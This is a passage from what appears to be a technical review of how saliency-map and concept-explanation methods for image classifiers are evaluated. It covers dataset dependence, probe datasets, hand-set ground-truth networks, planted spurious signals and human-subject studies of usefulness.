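Several of the methods are closely related. DeepLIFT compares the activation of each unit with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images. Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many starting images drawn from the training set, so training images affect its maps even when the explained image is held out. KernelSHAP hides patches of the image, as LIME does, but weights the altered copies so that the result approximates SHAP values.

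The researchers scored the maps with deletion, insertion and 11 other measures. One of these, *Sensitivity-n*, removes random sets of $n$ pixels and measures how closely the fall in the network's output correlates with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. Another, *Minimal subset deletion*, counts how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the network changes its prediction. The researchers also made a map of random numbers for every image and tested whether each method beat it by more than chance would explain. This is an undemanding test, and they suggest comparing against an edge detector as a harder one.

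On MNIST, most methods beat the random maps on nearly all scores, and the preprint reports the same for Fashion-MNIST. The journal version lists three more methods and uses a different statistical test. It reports that guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and its relatives, and a few others did significantly worse than the rest on Fashion-MNIST.

On the three datasets of large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on some scores, and DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients did better on others. The same division appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it does not require large images. On the house numbers of SVHN, however, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat the random maps on every score.

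Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the division comes from how detailed the maps are. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid and KernelSHAP scores whole patches, while the other three methods score individual pixels. A trial on ImageNet only partly supports this. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most scores but lost clearly on two. One was minimal subset deletion, where a method does well by finding the few pixels that change the prediction. The other removes whole patches in order of importance, which should suit a coarse map, so detail can't be the full explanation.

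The comparison between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT is the clearest example of a result that reverses. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images by most scores. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score. DeepSHAP takes much more computation, so a developer who relied on the ImageNet result could use more computation and get worse maps of handwritten digits.

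The weight-randomisation check from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* can also give different results on different datasets. In the journal version of their paper, Gevaert and colleagues failed a method if its maps for the trained network and a fully randomised one had a rank correlation above 0.2, ignoring the sign. Plain gradients and integrated gradients passed on all eight datasets, and guided backpropagation failed on all eight. XRAI, which scores patches, passed on MNIST but failed on others. MNIST was the only dataset on which XRAI's inventors had run the check.

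### How consistent the rankings are

A change in ranking from one dataset to another means little if the ranking already varies from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues measured this variation with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings on different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the rankings disagree half as much as random ones would, alpha is 0.5.

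Most scores ranked methods most consistently on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Consistency was generally lower on the larger images, though the 32-pixel and 224-pixel datasets showed no clear difference. So on photographs, the method with the best average can score worse than another method on many individual images. Insertion was among the least consistent scores on almost every dataset.

Some scores also become noisier as images grow. Sensitivity-n uses only 100 random sets of pixels, a tiny fraction of the possible sets in a large photograph. The researchers made a version that removes random sets of patches instead, and computed both versions 100 times on the same images. The patch version was far more stable on the large photographs. If a method beats random maps on MNIST but not on ImageNet under the original version, it may be no worse on ImageNet. The score may be too noisy there to detect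 the difference between the method and random maps.

The study also compared fill values. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a constant, a blurred and a random fill had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with one another, and insertion scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.89. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different fills mostly give redundant information. Picard and colleagues found that the deletion ranking of methods changed greatly with the fill. Both can be right, because the correlations compare scores across images for one method at a time. Suppose method A has deletion scores of 0.1 and 0.5 on two images with a grey fill, and 0.3 and 0.7 with a blurred fill. Method B has 0.2 and 0.6 with both. Each method's scores order the images the same way under both fills, but A is better than B only with the grey fill.

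### Separating the images from the network

In the eight-dataset comparison, the network changed along with the image size. When DeepLIFT beats DeepSHAP on MNIST but loses to it on ImageNet, the cause may be the digits, the small images, the ten classes, or the network, which has only two convolutional layers.

Comparisons within one image size are more informative because the network design stays the same. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had the same small design, but Grad-CAM and several other methods did worse on Fashion-MNIST. The networks for SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets were all ResNet-20, but DeepLIFT and its relatives avoided the trade-off between scores only on SVHN. The dataset can therefore affect the result even when the design stays the same, though each network learned different weights from its dataset.

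Networks of one design gave much the same division between methods whether they were trained on ImageNet, Caltech-256 or Places365, which are different collections of objects and scenes. This is some support for applying an ImageNet result to other everyday photographs with a similar network, but not to a different kind of network or to medical scans, which none of the eight datasets contains. The agreement is also only in the broad pattern, so two methods with similar scores could still rank in a different order on another dataset.

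A better-controlled experiment would resize all the images to the same dimensions and train one network design on each of the eight datasets. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels would separately test the effect of image size.

Gevaert and colleagues recommend that developers compare methods on their own data, and they describe a first step that takes little computation. In their ImageNet trial, they ran every score on 64 images, dropped scores that had an alpha below 0.3 or closely duplicated others, and used the rest for the full comparison. Selecting scores for consistency can keep some that are consistently wrong. The most consistent score on large images measured how well a map covers an artificial patch, and it may favour coarse maps whether or not they are faithful.

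### Concept explanations and the probe dataset

Concept explanations depend even more directly on the choice of images, because making one requires a probe dataset. Network Dissection and TCAV are two widely used methods.

*Network Dissection* names individual units of a network. The researcher runs the network on images in which annotators have outlined objects and parts, and marks the areas where a unit responds strongly. The researcher then names the unit after the concept whose outlines overlap most with those areas, if the overlap exceeds a threshold.

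*TCAV* tests whether a named concept affects a class. The researcher collects images with and without the concept, records the activations of one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction from "without" to "with" is the concept vector $v$. If $a$ is the layer's activation for an image and $h_c$ is the rest of the network up to the output for class $c$, the effect of the concept on that image is

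$$S = \nabla h_c(a) \cdot v .$$

A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept raises the class output. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive value.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice, changing only the probe dataset. The network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes from Places365. They used 19,733 labelled images from ADE20k, and then 10,103 from Pascal.

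They began with their own simple method, which predicts the network's answer from a weighted list of the concepts in the picture. The table shows some of the concepts with the largest weights.

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
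| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Both explanations of "bedroom" include "bed", but "plaything" and "road" are an implausible explanation of how a network recognises a hockey arena. Pascal may contain so few pictures resembling hockey arenas that the weights reflect chance details of a handful of images. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in how often concepts appear cause much of the disagreement. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

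Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 units it labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal. For example, one unit was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal. Some of the other differences were trivial, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

A unit might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this and found that the overlap for the other dataset's concept was mostly below the usual threshold of 0.04. That is weaker evidence against such units than it seems, because a rare concept can't reach a high overlap. If a unit responds strongly over an area 100 times as large as the area horses cover in a dataset's images, the overlap is at most 0.01, even if the unit responds to every horse. A better test would be to run the unit on a balanced set of horses and pool tables.

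For TCAV, the researchers used *cosine similarity* to compare the vectors that the two datasets gave for 32 concepts. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, with 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". The concept detectors had an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, where 0.5 is chance level, so poor detection does not explain the disagreement.

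Two vectors can detect a concept equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about a class. Suppose two activations always rise together when a picture contains a dog. A vector that uses only the first activation then detects dogs perfectly, and so does one that uses only the second. If the output for "cornfield" rises with the first activation and falls with the second, the TCAV result is that dogs support "cornfield" with the first vector and count against it with the second.

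The low similarity does not show how much of the disagreement comes from the change of dataset. Fitting two vectors on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much vectors differ by chance. Testing the ADE20k vector on Pascal images would show whether it at least detects the same thing as the Pascal vector.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. An ILSVRC 2012 classifier's own training images meet this criterion, but they are not held out. The validation images closely resemble the training images, and the network has not learned from most of them, so they would be a better choice if someone labelled the concepts in them.

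In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues question whether the labelled concepts are suitable at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network first detects those objects. The researchers trained simple linear detectors for the concepts and found that many concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they were meant to explain. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder than "bathroom". But the comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concept detectors used features from a network trained on ImageNet. The scene network might detect toilets better than those detectors do.

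### Concept explanations on random halves of a dataset

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change. They randomly split the images an explanation was based on into two groups and checked whether both gave the same result.

Their method looks for the smallest sets of concepts that matter to a prediction. An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set that preserves the prediction when the researcher erases every other concept from the network's activations. A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, so the method needs no images with concept labels, but it does need images to learn a mapping between CLIP's activations and those of the network under study.

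The researchers explain a type of answer, such as "correctly classified cars", by finding the most frequent explanations among its images. They list these for each group and compare the two lists by intersection over union, as localisation tests do with boxes. If two lists of five share four explanations, they contain six different explanations in total, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. For lists of up to five, the most frequent explanations were stable in most of the cases they studied. Longer explanations were less stable, partly because the measure counts two explanations as different even if they differ by a single concept.

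Canizales and colleagues argue that so much overlap is very unlikely by chance, given thousands of possible explanations. This is convincing evidence that the lists do not depend on a few odd images. It is much weaker evidence that they would stay the same on a different dataset, because two random halves of one dataset contain the same kinds of picture in nearly the same proportions. The explanations from ADE20k and Pascal could each be stable across random halves and still differ from each other.

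A stable explanation can also be implausible. For satellite images of annual crops, the most widely applicable explanations of CLIP's correct answers included "fairy" and "coal". These may be real quirks of CLIP or errors in the concept vectors, and splitting the images again would not show which.

One of the two datasets, RIVAL10, takes its ten classes from ImageNet, and two of the networks tested on it had already trained on ImageNet. If those networks had trained on some of the RIVAL10 photographs, a random split would put some of them in each half. High overlap would then not show that the explanations apply to photographs new to the network.

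### Objects pasted onto scenes

Nobody knows the correct explanation in any of these comparisons, so when two datasets favour different methods, researchers can't tell which result to trust. Some researchers therefore make images, and sometimes networks, for which they know at least part of the correct explanation.

Gevaert and colleagues describe a dataset that Yang and Kim (2019) made by pasting objects from MS COCO onto background scenes. Networks are trained to name either the object or the scene. In a picture of a dog in a kitchen, the dog should matter more to the network that names the object than to the one that names the scene. A method that marks the dog equally strongly for both is probably marking whatever stands out. Localisation scores on ordinary photographs cannot detect this error, because any map that falls on the dog scores well.

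The answer is only relative, indicating which network should depend more on the dog but not which parts of the dog either network uses. Gevaert and colleagues left the test out of their comparison because it requires networks trained on the composite pictures. This requirement also means the test cannot score explanations of an already trained ImageNet classifier.

### A network with hand-set weights

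Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designing the images is not enough, because a trained network may ignore the features the designer intended it to use. In their demonstration, the network was meant to use objects at both the centre and the edge of each picture, but it reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. A map that correctly left out the central objects would then have received a lower score.

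They therefore set the weights by hand. (They are a different group from the inventors of the pointing game.) Their main network receives a picture with patches of several colours on a plain background and names the foreground colour that covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour, it first has to recognise exact numbers. With ReLU, the usual operation that replaces negative values with zero, the network computes

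$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

For a whole number $x$, this is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ leaves 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, combine into a colour detector:

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

For an orange of (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that colour gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and a pixel of (255, 127, 1) gives 0. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore supports the answer, every pixel of another foreground colour counts against it, and the background has no effect.

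Zhang and colleagues score a map by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's total attribution that lies on relevant pixels, and recall measures how fully the map covers them. For pixels with attributions $a_j$ between −1 and 1, and true values $g_j$ of 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|} .$$

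Suppose a map's absolute scores add up to 50, of which 40 lie on the 100 relevant pixels. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. The researchers combine them as the $F_1$ score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.53, above their pass mark of 0.5.

Several methods passed only under certain conditions. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but failed when it also had to separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it. Integrated gradients passed when its starting image had the true background colour, a dark grey, but failed with the usual black. The grey background differs from a black starting image, so it can receive scores even though the network ignores it. Whether LIME passed depended on the software that divided the picture into patches. Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence, after the researchers blurred the true answer to allow for its coarse maps.

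Knowing the true answer also lets a researcher test the evaluation scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the true answer, and again by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n. They did this for two versions of the network, one that ignores colours it was not designed for and one that responds to them erratically, as a trained network may respond to an unfamiliar picture. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the true ranking.

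| Response to new colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

When the network responded erratically, the insertion ranking had almost no relation to the true one. This fits Picard and colleagues' finding that insertion scores come mostly from abnormal images. But insertion reached only 0.42 even when new colours had no effect, so strange inputs are not its only problem. The figures are not estimates for ImageNet, because the designers chose how erratic the network would be.

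### Planted signals in trained networks

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*) trained models in the ordinary way but planted a signal in the images. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, added to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

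They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. They took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured how often the answer changed to the planted class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if none of the three signals did it more than 10% of the time. This avoids the weakness of using designed images alone, because the researchers confirm that the signal changes the answer. The check does not prove that a network uses only the tag when the tag is present, although the study's ideal map marks only the tag.

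The table shows how closely the actual maps of tagged images resembled that ideal map. The maximum value, 1, means the maps are identical, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The first figure in each pair is for the network that relies on the tag, and the second is for the normal network.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
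| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A method can reveal reliance on the tag only if its maps differ between the two networks, and on the dog photographs they hardly do. Integrated gradients separates the networks by 0.21 on hands but only 0.02 on dogs. Plain gradients marks the tag slightly more for the network that ignores it. A researcher who tested only the network with the shortcut would have just the first figures, and would wrongly conclude that all four methods work best on the dog photographs.

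Guided backpropagation has the highest first figure on every dataset, but its second figures are also high. Judging by the earlier randomisation tests, this may be because its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

The attribution methods did not reliably reveal the blurred background. TCAV also missed the blur, but it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the attribution methods. TCAV did not reveal the shortcut when the researchers left the planted signal off its list of concepts. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects but are unreliable for discovering an unknown one.

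### Whether the results apply to ImageNet classifiers

The planted-signal experiments are closer to ImageNet practice than those on the colour-counting network, since they include ResNet-50 networks and photographs of dogs. A printed tag should be easier to find than most natural shortcuts, so a method's failure in these experiments is a good reason to doubt it elsewhere, but its success is weaker evidence that it will work there.

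Zhang and colleagues also applied their methods to a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. DeepSHAP again gave positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and integrated gradients highlighted different objects when the starting image changed. These examples suggest that the same weaknesses occur in real networks, but they don't show how often, because nobody knows the correct explanations for the network's outputs on those photographs. A failure on the colour network may also depend on that network's design. Every foreground pixel has exactly the same influence there, which is unlikely in an ImageNet classifier given a photograph of a dog.

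One test with a partly known answer does work on an already trained ImageNet network. *Impact Coverage*, one of the scores in the eight-dataset comparison, pastes onto the photograph a small patch designed to change the network's prediction. The change proves that the patch matters, and the score measures how well the map's top pixels cover it. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP clearly did best. Gevaert and colleagues warn that the network may need only part of the patch, in which case a precise map would score lower than a coarse one. Such patches also tend to have strong contrast, so an edge detector could score well. Mosaics of ImageNet photographs have a similar limit, since they show which tile should matter but not which pixels within it.

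Saliency-Bench instead collects real datasets in which people have marked the relevant regions. Researchers can use it to test whether a localisation ranking holds across several kinds of real picture, which they can't do with coloured patches or a planted tag. But the marks record what people consider relevant, so a map that is faithful to the network can score badly, as with ImageNet's boxes. A planted signal avoids this because the researcher can check that it changes the network's answer.

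## Studies with human participants

An explanation can describe a network correctly and still be useless to the person reading it. Some researchers therefore test whether explanations help people predict the network's answers or notice its mistakes.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well 1,150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk could learn to predict a classifier's answers. Each participant worked with one pair of classes and at most one kind of attribution map. In training, they saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then guessed the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. Everyone did this three times.

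Hiding the maps during the test keeps participants from reading the answer off them. If the maps were visible, a "method" that drew a circle for one class and a square for the other would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for a new image $x$. Let $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ be the guess of a person who trained on $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the guess of a person who trained on the same images without maps. The score is

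$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)} .$$

In one experiment, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps guessed 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers correctly in the three sessions, and people without maps guessed 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. Dividing the first group's scores by the second's gives 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, where 1 would mean that the maps made no difference. Colin and colleagues define the overall *utility* as the area under the curve of these ratios, and the published figure of 1.34 matches their average.

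The study used three pairs of classes:

- **Husky and wolf.** The researchers trained the classifier on biased photographs, so that it relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass.
- **Leaves of two plant families.** The researchers chose families that people cannot tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- **Red fox and kit fox, from ImageNet.** The classifier was a standard ResNet-50 that often confuses the two.

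On the husky and fox images, the classifier was wrong half the time, so a participant who always named the animal correctly would score 50%. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, which don't depend on the classifier. After the researchers screened out inattentive participants, 723 remained, about 30 per group. An asterisk in the table marks a utility significantly higher than that of the group without maps.

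| Map | Husky and wolf | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Attribution maps helped with the huskies and the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit on the foxes, because even the average gain of 9.5 percentage points from integrated gradients on the huskies was not statistically significant. But average accuracy on the foxes was lower with five of the six methods than with no map, so there is no sign of a missed benefit.

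The best method also changed with the images. Grad-CAM came first on the huskies and last on the foxes, while plain gradients did poorly on the huskies and tied for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a large feature such as a snowy background, and that finer maps suit the veins and edges of a leaf. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both the huskies and the leaves.

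### Why the maps did not help with the foxes

Colin and colleagues argue that an attribution map shows which part of an image the classifier used, but not what it used about that part. If the maps highlight the ears of both foxes, a participant still doesn't know whether the size, shape or colour of the ears matters.

To test this, the researchers cut out the patches that each method scored highest and measured how alike the patches from the two classes looked. Their measure approximates human judgements of similarity, with higher values for more similar patches. The values were 0.378 to 0.410 for the foxes and 0.241 to 0.309 for the huskies and wolves. Within the husky experiment, methods with less similar patches also had higher utility.

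The leaf results fit this account less well. Integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any value for the foxes, yet it significantly improved people's predictions. Similar patches may make maps harder to use, but there can't be a fixed level of similarity above which maps stop helping.

The experiments also differed in other ways that could explain the result. The husky classifier followed a simple rule by design, and people could learn it from 15 pictures. ResNet-50 may follow no simple rule when it confuses two foxes, in which case people could learn little from a map. Results from the groups without maps support this explanation, because their accuracy rose between the first and last sessions on the huskies (55.7% to 62.9%) and the leaves (70.1% to 78.6%) but not on the foxes (58.8% in both). Participants' prior knowledge also differed, since most would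 recognise a fox but not a plant family.

Colin and colleagues do not say whether the fox photographs came from the training or the validation images. If they were training images, ResNet-50 misclassified some of them even after training on them. Such photographs are probably unusual or mislabelled, which would make the classifier's behaviour even harder to predict.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a co-author of the study, offers two possible reasons why maps fail in complex cases. The maps may lack information about what the classifier sees, or the classifier may reason too differently from people, a problem that a better map would not fix.

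A fairer test of the similarity account would use one ImageNet classifier and several pairs of classes that it often confuses. The test would include pairs that look alike, such as the foxes, and pairs that look different but appear in the same photographs, such as "monitor" and "mouse". If maps helped only with the second kind, similarity would be a more convincing explanation than the network or the dataset.

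### Deletion scores and usefulness

Deletion scores did not predict which maps helped people. Colin and colleagues found that the least useful methods on the husky and leaf datasets had some of the best deletion scores. Overall, the relation between deletion scores and usefulness was weak and possibly negative, and insertion scores predicted usefulness no better. The study tested only six methods per dataset, so the evidence that maps with better deletion scores are less useful is weak.

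Deletion may still be a good measure of faithfulness despite this result, because a map of scattered pixels may show exactly what the classifier uses and still be unreadable. But a developer who wants to help users cannot choose a method by its deletion score alone.

### Checking whether a label is right

Explanations might also help people decide whether to accept a classifier's label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 people images with the label and confidence of a ResNet-34, and asked whether each label was right. One group saw only this information. Other groups also saw one of the following:

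- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map
- a map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the test image

About half the participants judged images from all of ImageNet, and the other half judged images of dogs from 120 breeds. All the test images came from the ILSVRC 2012 validation set, and the same network classified them. Unlike Colin and colleagues' comparison, this one therefore changes the subject of the photographs without changing the classifier.

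A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool the network. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The last two columns leave out the altered images.

| Aid | ImageNet | Dogs | Dogs, label correct | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
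| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest training images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. Grad-CAM hardly differed from the prominent-object map, which ignores the classifier. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with either the nearest training images or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone. When the network predicts the wrong breed, its training images of that breed often look almost the same as the dog being classified, so people accept the mistake.

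The result for dogs also depends on how often the classifier is right. Compared with confidence alone, the nearest training images raised participants' accuracy by 4.4 points on correct labels and lowered it by 8.7 points on wrong ones, so the images should help overall if more than about two thirds of the labels are correct. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered images to match how often each kind occurs in practice, after which the nearest training images were the best aid for dogs, at 82.9%. A rule that accepts any label above a confidence threshold scored 81.1%, better than people with confidence scores or heat maps.

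Two features of the study affect how far the result for training images applies elsewhere. Every participant, including those in the confidence-only group, saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so the study measures the benefit of additional, closely matched examples. Some matches may also have been unusually close because ImageNet's training and validation sets contain related photographs. For one picture labelled "caldron", the search found a training image of the same man. Photographs from a new source would rarely have such a match.

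A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers found a difference in the same direction. The six who saw the nearest training images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Localisation scores also predicted people's decisions poorly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these scores and human accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22, and in the other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07. However, only about two people judged each image with each aid, so accuracy on each image was very noisy. This would have kept the correlations low even if localisation mattered.

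### Predicting the response of single units

Other studies use ImageNet photographs as the explanation itself. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could learn what activates a unit of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

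In the main experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with *feature visualisations*, synthetic images that software adjusts until they strongly activate the unit. Without references, they did little better than chance.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with more than 1,900 people, nine networks and 767 units. Participants were about 80% accurate with photographs for every network, and photographs again helped more than synthetic images did.

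The answer depended heavily on the test photographs. The main experiment used photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks, accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. These strongly activating photographs were still around the 99th percentile, which only about 12,800 training images exceed. People had therefore learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most without learning much about how it responds to others.

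Both studies used different photographs for reference and test, so participants could not succeed by recognising a picture they had just seen. Borowski and colleagues took both sets from the validation images. In the later study, Zimmermann and colleagues took both from the training images, so most of the networks had been trained on every photograph in the test.

The gap between 92% and 80% does not measure the effect of this choice, because the studies also differed in their participants and units. Indirect evidence suggests the effect is small. Two of the nine networks had learned from 400 million web images instead of starting with ImageNet, and people predicted their units about as well as those of the other seven. A direct test would use training images as references and compare people's accuracy on training and validation images for the same units.

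### Recent studies

Researchers still use the prediction task. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants study images with explanations and the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for images alone. A control group trains without explanations. This design has the same main safeguards as Colin and colleagues' experiment, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated their comparison of several attribution methods across several datasets.

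*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses two datasets, but it compares networks instead of explanation methods. 65 graduate students rated plain gradient maps for ten test images from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. Each image had maps from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with added smoothing. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

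Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but not whether the maps help them understand the network. On average, participants in a study by Borowski and colleagues rated the synthetic images as neither intuitive nor unintuitive, yet used them to predict the units' responses well above chance.
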